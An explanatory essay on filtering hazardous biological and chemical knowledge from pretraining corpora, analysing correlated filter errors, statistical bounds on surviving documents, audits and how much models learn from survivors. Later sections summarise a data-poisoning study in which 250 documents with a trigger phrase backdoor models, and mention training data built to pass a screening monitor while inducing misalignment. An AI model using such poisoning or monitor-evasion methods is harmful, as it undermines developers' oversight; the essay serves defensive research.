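In the most direct test of an extra data filter, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added a list of weapons-related names to their fine-tuned classifier and found no consistent benefit. They suggest that the classifier may already have caught much of the harmful material containing those names.

If that is right, the classifier caught nearly every harmful document that the list caught. If it caught all of them, the list would miss every harmful document that the classifier missed, so adding the list would not reduce the number of survivors. The correlation between their errors could still be modest, because the list may miss many harmful documents that the classifier catches.

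However, Chen and colleagues compared the multiple-choice scores of models trained on the filtered data rather than measuring joint misses, and the same result could have arisen in other ways. The list may have caught additional harmful documents that did not help models answer the test questions. It may also have caught some that did help, but removed enough ordinary chemistry along with them to cancel the benefit.

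The test could also have missed a small improvement. At the final threshold, the classifier alone lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so if the list had removed a further 5% of the remaining knowledge, accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.3 points, which is less than that uncertainty.

The results from adding a second classifier, a large model following written instructions, are even harder to interpret. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the score. If the second classifier checked only what the first had flagged, it probably released some harmful documents, which would mean that the two classifiers did not make identical mistakes. But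 how well any-flag removal works depends on whether the second classifier would catch what the first misses, and in this arrangement it would never have seen those documents.

O'Brien and colleagues derived the keyword list and the classifier in their biological filters from the same scientific papers, and both depend on the judgement of the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. This overlap is evidence that the two filters could miss the same documents, which could happen in at least three ways.

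- A harmful subject that the papers do not cover would contribute no keywords to the list and no examples to the classifier.
- Llama decided which keywords indicate biological risk and which web documents count as harmful. If it wrongly considers some topic harmless, it could leave the topic's keywords off the list and teach the classifier to pass documents about it. It labelled about 89% of the web documents in the classifier's training data as harmless.
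- Those web documents all came from the set that the keyword list had flagged. The classifier therefore learned from no web page that the list had missed.

All three are plausible consequences of the design, but the team did not measure how often the two filters miss the same documents.

An experiment by Gorbett and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much shared training examples matter in another setting. When they trained the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the data instead of on the same claims, the error correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other, while joint errors stayed the same. Using different examples from the same source therefore made little difference. The biological filters also share the type of document and the model that judged what was harmful. Varying these might have a larger effect, but Gorbett and colleagues did not test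 that.

Under escalation, fewer harmful documents survive when the filters miss the same ones. In the earlier illustration, where the keyword list misses 2% of harmful documents and the classifier misses 5%, complete overlap would reduce the survivors from 6.9% to 5%. The common sources would become a problem if the developer switched to any-flag removal and expected each filter to catch what the other missed. With the same miss rates, 0.1% of harmful documents would survive if the misses were independent, and 2% would survive if they overlapped completely.

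### From question answering to filters

The correlations measured on language models may overstate the correlation between filters. The studies mostly tested general-purpose models trained on similar text, while a keyword list or a fingerprint match works on a different principle. Filters that work on different principles may tend to miss different documents, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. The models were also wrong on roughly a tenth to a third of the items in many of the tests, and the correlation could be different for filters that miss only a few per cent.

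There are reasons to expect high values too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. When Josef Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them. The multiple-choice version largely hid these shared failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess correctly, and in a large group some model usually does. A filter that finds nothing suspicious in a document lets it through instead of guessing, so filtering is more like the version without options.

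The table shows what correlations of this size would mean for three filters that each miss 10% of harmful documents. It assumes that the filters come from one population, as Eckhardt and Lee do. The last column uses the beta distribution that fitted Kohli's nine models.

| Error correlation | Each pair misses | All three miss: possible range | All three miss: beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
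| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.22 (three-filter case) | 3.0% | 0.9% to 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.35 | 4.2% | 1.7% to 3.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.45 | 5.1% | 2.6% to 4.8% | 3.3% |

*Expected joint miss rates for three similar filters with miss rates of 10%.*

At a correlation of 0.35, which is typical of the studies above, about 24 times as many harmful documents survive as would if the filters' errors were independent. The third filter catches 90% of all harmful documents, but only about 43% of those the first two miss.

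## Can the overlaps be measured well enough to trust a bound?

Most measurements of error correlation between language models come from other tasks, so a developer who wants a bound for a particular set of filters has to measure how those filters' errors overlap. The developer can try to do this by running the filters on documents already known to be harmful, estimating what the filters missed from what they caught, or checking a sample of the text the filters kept.

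### Testing on known harmful documents

The most direct method is to collect n harmful documents, run every filter on each of them, and count how many get past all the filters. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance that none gets past is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So if none gets past, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents with no joint misses, and showing that it is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000.

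To pass such a test reliably, the filters need a true joint miss rate well below the limit. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, a set of 3,000 documents would contain three joint misses on average, and three misses support a limit no lower than 0.26%.

Counting the harmful documents that every filter misses requires no inclusion–exclusion and no assumption about how the filters' errors are related, because the same documents go through all the filters. If 1.4% of harmful documents survive in the three-filter case, a test on 1,000 harmful documents would find about 14 joint misses. The 95% upper limit would then be about 2.2%, which is lower than the 3% bound obtained from perfect knowledge of the pairwise figures.

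The sieve-type bounds are useful when the developer has measured only some groups of filters together, perhaps because different teams tested them on different documents. The bound then uses the upper confidence limit of each measured rate. If two filters both miss the same 30 of 1,000 documents, the limit for that pair is about 4%, so the bound on the share that all three filters miss is 4% instead of 3%. A developer who measures three pairs and uses the lowest limit is more likely to get one that is too low by chance. Splitting the 5% risk of error among the pairs corrects for this and raises the limit for zero misses in n documents from 3/n to about 4.1/n.

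Putting separately measured overlaps into the full inclusion–exclusion sum gives a much larger error than counting the joint misses directly. If a developer estimated each of the seven overlaps in the three-filter case from a separate sample of 1,000 documents, the standard error of the result would be 2.9 percentage points, twice the quantity being estimated. Counting the joint misses directly in one sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.37 points. The large overlaps have large sampling errors, which cancel only if all the overlaps are measured on the same documents.

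The 3/n rule also requires n independent draws. O'Brien and colleagues had 9,782 harmful documents in the first test of their blocklist, but only 2,444 were original papers, and the rest were rewrites of them. A rewrite keeps much of the paper's vocabulary, so a filter that catches one version will often catch the others. If all the versions of a paper always passed or failed together, the test would have only 2,444 independent draws, and finding no joint misses would support a limit of 0.12%, compared with 0.03% for 9,782 independent draws.

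Finding enough harmful documents is difficult. If one document in a thousand is harmful, annotators would have to read about three million random documents to find 3,000 harmful ones. Using the filters to find them would save most of this work, but the resulting set would leave out the documents that every filter misses. Developers therefore take test documents from elsewhere, such as a benchmark or a language model.

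### Test documents that do not resemble the corpus

Suppose that a share w of the harmful documents in the corpus belong to kinds that do not appear in the test set at all. The filters might miss every one of them. With no joint misses in the test, the joint miss rate in the corpus could then be as high as

w + (1 − w)·3/n.

If w is 5%, a perfect result on 3,000 documents supports a limit of 5.1%, and a perfect result on three million supports 5.0%. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the test data and the data found in actual use.

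In experiments at Anthropic, the classifier that scored best on the synthetic documents of Chen and colleagues was part of the corpus filter that performed worst. The classifier ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a version of the same model had written the test documents as answers to benchmark questions. Few pages in a web corpus look like such answers. Besides this distribution shift, the team suggests that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn the nuances from labelled examples.

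The two-step arrangement may also have contributed to the poor result, but anyone ranking the classifiers by their scores on the synthetic set would have expected the opposite.

In the biological case, the labels came almost entirely from scientific papers. O'Brien's team thinks it plausible that papers are the most common source of the knowledge they wanted to remove, in which case w could be small. When they widened the collection, they mostly added harmless texts, on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law. About nine in ten of the harmful documents in their larger test set were still papers or rewrites of papers. Estimating w would require finding harmful text in the corpus without relying on the keywords or the classifier.

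A developer who knows the mix of documents in the corpus can test each kind separately and weight the results, but needs a large enough sample of every kind. Suppose there are ten kinds, and none of the 300 documents tested from each gets past all the filters. The developer can then limit the joint miss rate to only about 1% for any one kind, but to 0.1% overall if the kinds are equally common in the corpus.

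### Using the test set to choose the thresholds

Developers often use labelled documents to adjust filters as well as to test them. If they lower the thresholds until a test set shows no joint misses, the 3/n rule no longer holds for that set, because they chose the thresholds to get that result.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections for evidence. In technology-assisted review, a classifier ranks the documents and reviewers work down the list until they have found enough of the relevant ones. A common rule is to stop once they have found the desired share of a random sample of relevant documents. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) prove in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this rule falls short of the target on average. With a sample of ten and a target of half, reviewers stop at the fifth sample document. In a large collection, they have then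 found an average of 5/11 of the relevant documents, or 45%.

The denominator is 11 because ten sample documents divide the ranking into eleven gaps of equal average size. Waiting for the sixth sample document would give 6/11, or 55%, which meets the target.

Conformal risk control applies the same correction to any adjustable system. Suppose the developer links the thresholds of all the filters to one setting, so that tightening it can turn misses into catches but never the reverse. The developer runs the filters on n known harmful documents and picks the loosest setting at which

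(joint misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the joint miss rate to be guaranteed. The 1 added to the misses stands for the next harmful document, which the developer has not seen and therefore counts as a miss in advance.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the next document from the n labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 documents. At a setting that lets through at most a share α of all n + 1, its chance of getting through is therefore at most α. The developer's setting is at least this strict, because the developer's calculation counts the next document as a miss whether or not the filters would catch it. The method also works with losses other than a simple miss, such as the share of a document's harmful tokens that remain, as long as the loss has a known maximum and never rises when the developer tightens the setting.

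The result does not depend on how the filters' errors are correlated, so it avoids the problem that made the sieve bounds unreliable. It also needs fewer documents. For α = 0.1%, 999 labelled documents with no joint misses are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule. But the guarantee holds only on average over the labelled sets the developer might have drawn. If the developer loosens the thresholds until the next step would let through the first of 999 labelled documents, there is a 37% chance that the true joint miss rate is above 0.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 documents, as under the 3/n rule.

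The assumption that nothing distinguishes the next document from the labelled ones is called exchangeability. Formally, every order of the n + 1 documents must be equally likely. A random sample of the corpus's harmful documents satisfies this assumption. Scientific papers used to set thresholds for web pages violate it, as does a labelled set that the developer has already used to train the filters. Text written to evade the filters also violates it, so a miss rate measured on ordinary documents gives no guarantee against such text. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data made to evade a screening monitor could pass it and still make a small model misaligned.

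### Estimating the misses from the catches

The filters' own flags are another source of information from the actual corpus. If a developer runs each filter over the whole corpus and reviewers confirm which flagged documents are harmful, the developer knows the exact size of every overlap. The only unknown left in the inclusion–exclusion formula is H, the total number of harmful documents.

Ecologists have long estimated such totals by capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Statisticians use the same idea with overlapping lists of people. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) mentions counts of HIV patients, casualties in armed conflicts and victims of modern slavery.

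Take two filters that both catch 8,750 harmful documents. The first also catches 750 that the second misses, and the second catches 250 that the first misses. Of the 9,000 documents that the second filter catches, the first misses 250, or 2.8%. If the first filter also misses 2.8% of the documents that the second does not catch, the number that both miss is

750 × 250 / 8,750 ≈ 21.

This is the standard estimate, and it puts the total at about 9,771 harmful documents, of which 0.2% survive.

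But the three observed counts would be the same if both filters missed 250 documents, so the counts can't be used to tell whether 250 or the standard estimate is right. With 250, the total would be 10,000, the miss rates 5% and 10%, and the joint miss rate 2.5%, as in the earlier pair of filters with an error correlation of about 0.3. The first filter would miss 250 of the 1,000 documents that the second misses, or 25%, instead of the 2.8% that the standard estimate assumes.

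The estimate is too low whenever the filters tend to miss the same documents. The first filter then catches a smaller share of the documents the second misses than of those the second catches, but the developer can measure only the latter share. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) says that a common cause of underestimates in animal studies is that some individuals are easier to detect than others. If the filters tend to miss different documents, the estimate is too high. *drpop* (2021) notes that identifying the total requires some assumption that the lists (here, the documents each filter catches) do not depend on one another.

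A developer could divide the documents into groups, for instance by length or subject, and assume the filters' errors are independent only within each group. This works if the groups capture whatever makes documents hard for both filters. In Kohli's experiment with nine language models, grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them explained very little of the models' shared errors, which is discouraging for this approach.

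The method also depends on careful review of the flagged documents. If the review left another 750 harmless documents in the group caught only by the first filter, the estimate would double to 43. Under escalation, the method cannot be used because the second filter never processes what the first one misses.

### More filters and the limits of the data

With three filters, a developer can estimate how much the errors of each pair depend on each other, but must still make one assumption, usually that the dependence between two filters is the same among documents the third catches as among those it misses. To estimate how many documents get past all three, the developer multiplies the number caught by all three by each of the three counts of documents caught by only one filter, then divides by the product of the three counts of documents caught by exactly two.

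We can try this on two earlier versions of the three-filter case. In one, a ninth of the harmful documents are disguised, and each filter misses half of these. In the other, 2.4% of the harmful documents get past any possible filter. The two versions have the same miss rates and pairwise overlaps.

| | A ninth are disguised | 2.4% are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| True number of survivors | 1,400 | 2,456 |
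| Three-filter estimate | 2,019 | 46 |
| Chao's lower bound | 474 | 46 |

*Survivors among 100,000 harmful documents, estimated only from the documents that at least one filter catches.*

The three-filter estimate is almost 50% too high in the first version and about one-fiftieth of the true number in the second. In the second, it includes the 46 documents that all three filters miss by chance but none of the 2,410 that no filter can detect. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* warns that wrongly assuming everyone is equally easy to detect can bias an estimate in arbitrary ways, and the table shows errors in both directions even though the method allows for some dependence.

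Chao's lower bound, in the last row, takes a more cautious approach. Let f₁ be the number of harmful documents that exactly one of T filters catches and f₂ the number that exactly two catch. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, gives the formula, which Anne Chao published in 1989:

survivors ≥ (T − 1)·f₁² / (2T·f₂).

The formula assumes Eckhardt and Lee's model, where p is the chance that any one filter catches a given document. The expected values of f₀ (the number of survivors), f₁ and f₂ are proportional to the averages of (1 − p)ᵀ, T·p(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹ and ½T(T − 1)·p²(1 − p)ᵀ⁻². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of p(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹ is at most the product of the averages of (1 − p)ᵀ and p²(1 − p)ᵀ⁻². Rearranging this gives the bound.

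The two sides are equal if every catchable document has the same p and no documents are undetectable. Any variation in p leaves more survivors than the formula gives. In a real sample, the estimate can exceed the true number by chance or because the filters' miss rates differ greatly. For the two filters above, the formula gives 29, but the true number would be 21 if their errors were independent.

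There is no matching upper bound, because the corpus could contain any number of extra documents with p close to zero and the observed counts would hardly change. Mao gives an example from a real study in which 187 people appeared on one list, 56 on two and 28 on three. Mixtures of just two kinds of people reproduce these counts exactly with 209, 234, 263 or 297 people on none of the lists.

Collecting more data does not solve this. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes, so even very large samples would not distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same distribution of data.

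The number of unseen animals can be impossible to determine from capture data even when no animal is almost impossible to catch. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with six rounds of trapping in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point. In one population, the animals' chances of capture per round are spread evenly between about 1% and 76%. The other has three types of animal, with chances of 16%, 45% and 69% per round. Both populations produce exactly the same distribution of observed captures, but for every 100 animals seen, 22 are unseen in the first and 15 in the second. Under two other common models, whose predictions differ too little to tell apart without an enormous sample, the number unseen per 100 seen is 83 or 156.

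Link later concluded that without strong assumptions the observed counts "tell us essentially nothing" about the number unseen. Mao calls this too pessimistic, because the data do support lower bounds. If a study had found 20,000 people in Los Angeles who inject drugs, public health officials would benefit from knowing that there were at least 30,000. A lower bound is less useful to a filter developer, because a high one would show that the filters are not good enough, but a low one would not show that they are. Gorbett and colleagues obtain a bound without labels by counting contradictions that two models both accept, but it has the same limitation because it is also only a lower bound on shared errors.

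Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of capture is above some threshold, instead of the full total. Their estimates of this smaller number are much more stable. For harmful documents, this number would leave out the documents least likely to be caught, which make up a large part of the survivors.

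### Auditing what the filters kept

An audit of the kept text avoids this problem by looking for survivors directly. Lawyers call their version an elusion test. After searching a collection for evidence, they draw a random sample from the documents they set aside as irrelevant and check it for relevant ones.

*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron. Lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches over documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%, though 79% of what they retrieved was relevant. Someone who read only the retrieved documents, as Chen and colleagues did with flagged ones, would have thought the searches were going well.

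A low rate in an elusion test can still mean many missed documents, because the set of discarded documents is so large. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, an American patent dispute, one party checked 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents in 2023 and found two relevant ones. That rate of 0.08% implies about 490 relevant documents in the whole set, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,800. The party had just produced 54 documents. One further search term then turned up 28 more, all relevant.

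The multiplier is far larger for a pretraining corpus. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues left about 375 million of the 410 million pretraining documents in place. Suppose an auditor read a random sample of 10,000 of these and found nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of the retained documents, or about 113,000, could still be harmful.

The value of this result would depend on how many documents were harmful at the start. If one document in a thousand was harmful, or 410,000 in all, the audit would show only that the blocklist caught at least 72% of them. To confirm a miss rate of at most 2%, the auditor would have to read about 137,000 documents without finding a harmful one. If only one document in ten thousand was harmful, a sample of 10,000 from the unfiltered corpus would contain none 37% of the time, so a clean audit would be weak evidence that the filter had done anything.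 Grossman and Cormack make the same criticism of elusion tests. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing still has an elusion rate of only 1%.

Sampling more heavily where survivors are likely makes an audit more efficient. A developer could take one sample from documents that contain exactly one listed term, one fewer than the blocklist requires, and another from the rest. If 20 million documents contained one term and a random sample of 10,000 of them turned up nothing harmful, the upper bound on survivors in that group would be about 6,000. The other 355 million documents would still need a large sample, since a harmful page in everyday language may contain no listed term.

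The audit must also cover everything that stayed in the corpus. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on the website of the trade association ACEDS by Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers on such tests, reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample, drawn only from documents that no reviewer had read, suggested that a review had found 100% of the relevant documents. The figure was 64% when an expert read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had treated each document. The elusion sample had left out the many relevant documents that human reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. In a filtering pipeline with escalation, the corresponding mistake would be to audit what the blocklist passed but not what the classifier released.

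### An auditor with the same blind spots

So far the calculation has assumed that the auditor recognises every harmful document. If the auditor recognises only a share c of the survivors, a clean sample of n documents supports a limit of

3 / (n·c).

Human auditors make mistakes. In an experiment that Grossman and Cormack published in 2011, reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, and 59% on average. If auditors find only 59% of the harmful documents, the estimate of 113,000 possible survivors rises to about 190,000. Reviewers also judge a document differently if they know it comes from the discarded pile, so Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing these documents with others and hiding where each came from.

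No team of people could read hundreds of thousands of documents quickly, so a developer may prefer to use a language model as the auditor. The value of c should then be the model's catch rate on harmful documents that the filters missed, not on harmful documents in general, because the model sees only what passed the filters. In the earlier calculation with an error correlation of 0.35, a third filter caught 90% of all harmful documents but only about 43% of those that had passed the first two. An auditor with that 43% catch rate would raise the limit from 113,000 to about 260,000.

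Adding known harmful documents to the audit sample gives an estimate of c, but the estimate is probably too high, since somebody was able to identify those documents as harmful. Running the filters on them first and keeping only those that get through would make them more like the real survivors.

Llama 3.3 70B would be a particularly poor auditor for the biological filters because both already depend on its judgement. If it wrongly classifies a topic as harmless, c is close to zero for that topic, and the audit could find no harmful documents at any sample size, even if every document on the topic remained in the corpus.

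## What does a count of survivors say about what the model learns?

Even a perfect audit would give the developer only a count of surviving documents, but what matters is what the model can do. Suppose 1,000 harmful documents survive. They could be 1,000 copies of one news report about an old attack, which would teach the model very little, or 1,000 different laboratory protocols. Documents also differ in length. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used as examples of harmful text average about 6,200 tokens, far more than a typical forum post. Counting tokens instead of documents corrects for length, but not for duplication or usefulness.

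A model might also learn a harmful capability even if no harmful documents survived the filters. Rathi and Radford point out that a classifier detects text about a subject, while the text that builds a capability may be different and harder to recognise. Their example is GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from English web pages containing only occasional French phrases. A filter for French documents would have removed almost nothing.

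*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) provides some evidence that this matters. The study treats biology as the unwanted subject and compares two document filters with a method that confines what the model learns from biology text to certain parameters, which the developer can later remove. At the same performance on general text, this method suppressed biology knowledge more than either filter did. A likely reason is that documents without a biology label still contain some biology, which a model trained on filtered data learns.

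### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, then tested them on the WMDP benchmark's four-choice questions about biological risk. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a cloze format, in which the model never sees the four answers together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one.

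| Filtering | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Escalation in both training phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% |

*Accuracy on questions about biological risk in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. Guessing gives 25%.*

The blocklist alone leaves fewer survivors than escalation, but the two averages differ by only 0.6 points, which is less than the sampling error of about one point that each average has with this number of questions. The model therefore learned little from the documents that the classifier released, as far as these questions can measure.

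If knowledge were proportional to the number of harmful documents the model reads, the blocklist's 98% recall would have left 2% of the unfiltered model's 14.7-point lead over guessing, or 0.3 points, but it left 4.9 points. The blocklist may have missed a larger share of harmful documents on the web than in the test, or a model may need only a few documents to learn much of the material. Knowledge of ordinary biology may also be enough to answer some of the questions.

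The test format matters as much as any of these. After blocklist filtering, the model showed no measurable knowledge on the cloze test but kept 58% of the lead over guessing on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien's team checked whether the filtered model was less used to multiple-choice tests. Training on about 99,000 more documents in that format raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so unfamiliarity does not explain the gap between them. Some of the remaining multiple-choice score could still come from tricks for eliminating wrong answers.

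Chen and colleagues measured a smaller effect. Accuracy on their weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. That reduction doesn't show what share of the harmful documents the filter caught. The filter may have caught most of them while the model learned the answers from the rest or from ordinary chemistry, or it may have caught far fewer, because the team chose a threshold that did no significant damage to other abilities. The result is also weak evidence about whether this filter was better or worse than the biological one, since the models, subjects and definitions of harm were all different.

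All these scores measure what a model has stored. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with a search tool could therefore use harmful information that was not in its training data.

Filtering also seems to work better against some kinds of harm than others. O'Brien's team notes that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. If they are right, a count of survivors would be a much weaker guide to a model's toxicity than to its knowledge of virology.

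### How much do labelling errors matter?

Rathi and Radford measured how well a filtered model predicts medical text, their stand-in for harmful text, and calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. An unfiltered model would match their largest filtered model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, with less than 1/7,000 of the compute when the filter removed medical tokens, and with about 1/30 when it removed whole documents.

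The difference may come partly from medical sentences inside documents that are mostly about something else. A document filter is correct to keep these documents, so they don't count as survivors, but the model is still trained on the medical sentences in them.

To find out how much errors matter, the researchers randomly flipped some of the token classifier's labels between medical and non-medical. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 1% of its labels would raise that to 11.8%. Small increases in error from this starting level made filtering much less effective, while further increases had less and less effect. A small improvement to a good filter can therefore help more than an equal improvement to a poor one.

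This result does not directly show how the joint miss rate affects what the model learns. Random flips spread the errors evenly over the medical text and also remove some harmless tokens. Real filters tend to miss the same difficult documents, which leaves some subjects nearly intact and others nearly absent.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, accepting low precision to get very high recall. This worked in Rathi and Radford's experiments with aggressive filtering because a large enough model can learn the other subjects from the text that remains. The method therefore requires enough compute to make up for the harmless text that is lost. Adding filters under any-flag removal has a similar effect to lowering the threshold.

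### Does the share or the number of survivors matter?

If a corpus grows tenfold and the filters keep the same miss rate, ten times as many harmful documents survive, but they make up the same share of the training data. Whether the model is then more dangerous depends on whether it responds to the share or to the number.

The clearest evidence that the count matters comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever the prompt contained the trigger. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents,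 but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the smaller models made little difference.

If harmful knowledge behaved the same way, filters would have to improve as corpora grew. Keeping the number of survivors below 250 would require a joint miss rate below 0.25% with 100,000 harmful documents, and below 0.0025% with ten million.

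The 250 poisoned documents all train the model to do one thing, produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and almost nothing in the clean data contradicts it. But 250 surviving papers may contain thousands of facts that each appear once. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites synthetic experiments in which models needed about 1,000 exposures to memorise facts almost perfectly, and notes that learning from natural text appears to be slower. That is about four times the 250 exposures in the poisoning case, a smaller difference than the one between a single behaviour and thousands of facts.

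How well a model learns facts can depend heavily on their share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above about 30%, its accuracy began to rise steadily.

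Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it improves predictions most. A rare fact is not worth storing until the model has learned more common patterns. This would also explain why poisoning is so easy, because a rule about gibberish takes very little capacity and improves the prediction of hundreds of tokens in every poisoned document.

The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency at which a fact must appear for a model to learn it falls roughly in proportion to 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters. Under the usual rule for efficient training, the amount of text grows in proportion to M, so the number of times a fact must appear changes only as 1/M^0.15. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, would need about 30% fewer appearances. Between the smallest and largest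 models in the poisoning experiment, the drop would be about 37%, which the researchers could easily have missed because they tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents. This extrapolates from small models, but it suggests that when the model and the corpus grow together, the number of survivors per fact is a better guide to what the model learns than their share. If only the corpus grows, the share matters again.

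Real facts may not have such sharp thresholds. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall as a gradual function of how often a fact has appeared in training, because there may be no clear moment when the model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets, and that when a fact first appears may also matter.

### Survivors on the same subject

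If a fact has to appear a certain number of times before the model learns it, what the model learns depends on how the survivors are distributed across facts. Suppose 100,000 harmful documents cover 1,000 facts, with 100 documents for each, and the model needs 50 documents to learn a fact. In the earlier example with disguised documents, three filters left 1,400 survivors. If these are spread evenly, an average of 1.4 documents remain per fact, and the model learns none of the facts. If they instead cover only 14 facts, all 100 documents about each one remain, and the model learns all 14.

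Gu and colleagues found that a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they kept 56% of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, the model's accuracy on the biographies rose to about 40%.

Shared errors raise the number of survivors above what multiplying the miss rates predicts. If the filters tend to miss the same subject, shared errors also concentrate the survivors in that subject. The joint miss rate measures the increase in number but not the concentration, unless the developer reports it separately for each subject.

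### A hundred thousand tokens of fine-tuning

Much less text seems to be enough when someone fine-tunes the finished model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus, measured in tokens, and trained models on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did.

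| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed | As a share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 0.006% |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 0.003% |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 0.001% |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% |

*Fine-tuning that undid document filtering, as measured by how well the model predicts PubMed text.*

The number of tokens hardly changed while the amount of pretraining text grew about ninefold, much as in the poisoning experiment. But 100,000 tokens of medical text surviving in the corpus probably would not undo the filter. The classifier's test results suggest that roughly 9% of the corpus was medical. If the filter missed 1% of that, the largest model was trained on more than 20 million medical tokens during pretraining, and it still predicted medical text worse than the unfiltered model until the fine-tuning.

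A model learns more easily from fine-tuning text than from stray text in a corpus. Fine-tuning text arrives all at once, after the model has learned the language and much of the neighbouring biology, and the attacker chooses the learning rate that works fastest. Text that survives the filters may appear early in pretraining, with billions of unrelated tokens after it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and isolated facts may fade in a similar way.

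The measure also makes recovery look more complete than it probably is. 100,000 tokens is about 16 papers of the length found in the biological collection. These cannot contain most of the facts in the PubMed articles used for testing, so the model must have improved largely by adapting to the vocabulary and style of medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with questions instead and reported substantial resistance after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biological papers. Their model was also larger and their subject narrower, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

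Easy fine-tuning is a serious problem for a developer who releases a model's parameters, however many documents survive filtering. Glarou and Jaggi made fine-tuning harder by regularly training the model, during pretraining, to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning at the largest model size, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. But the method can use only documents that the classifier caught, so it can counteract what the model learns from survivors only if the effect carries over to them.

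### Larger models

Rathi and Radford found that both token and document filtering became more effective as they increased model size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filters miss.

The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so there is less conflict here than it seems. The filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly. Suppose document filtering kept its slowdown of 30 times while a developer increased training compute a thousandfold. The new filtered model would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 33 times the original compute. Filtering would still hold it back, but it could have learned far more than the original model did without any filter. This absolute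 level of knowledge matters most to a developer worried about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

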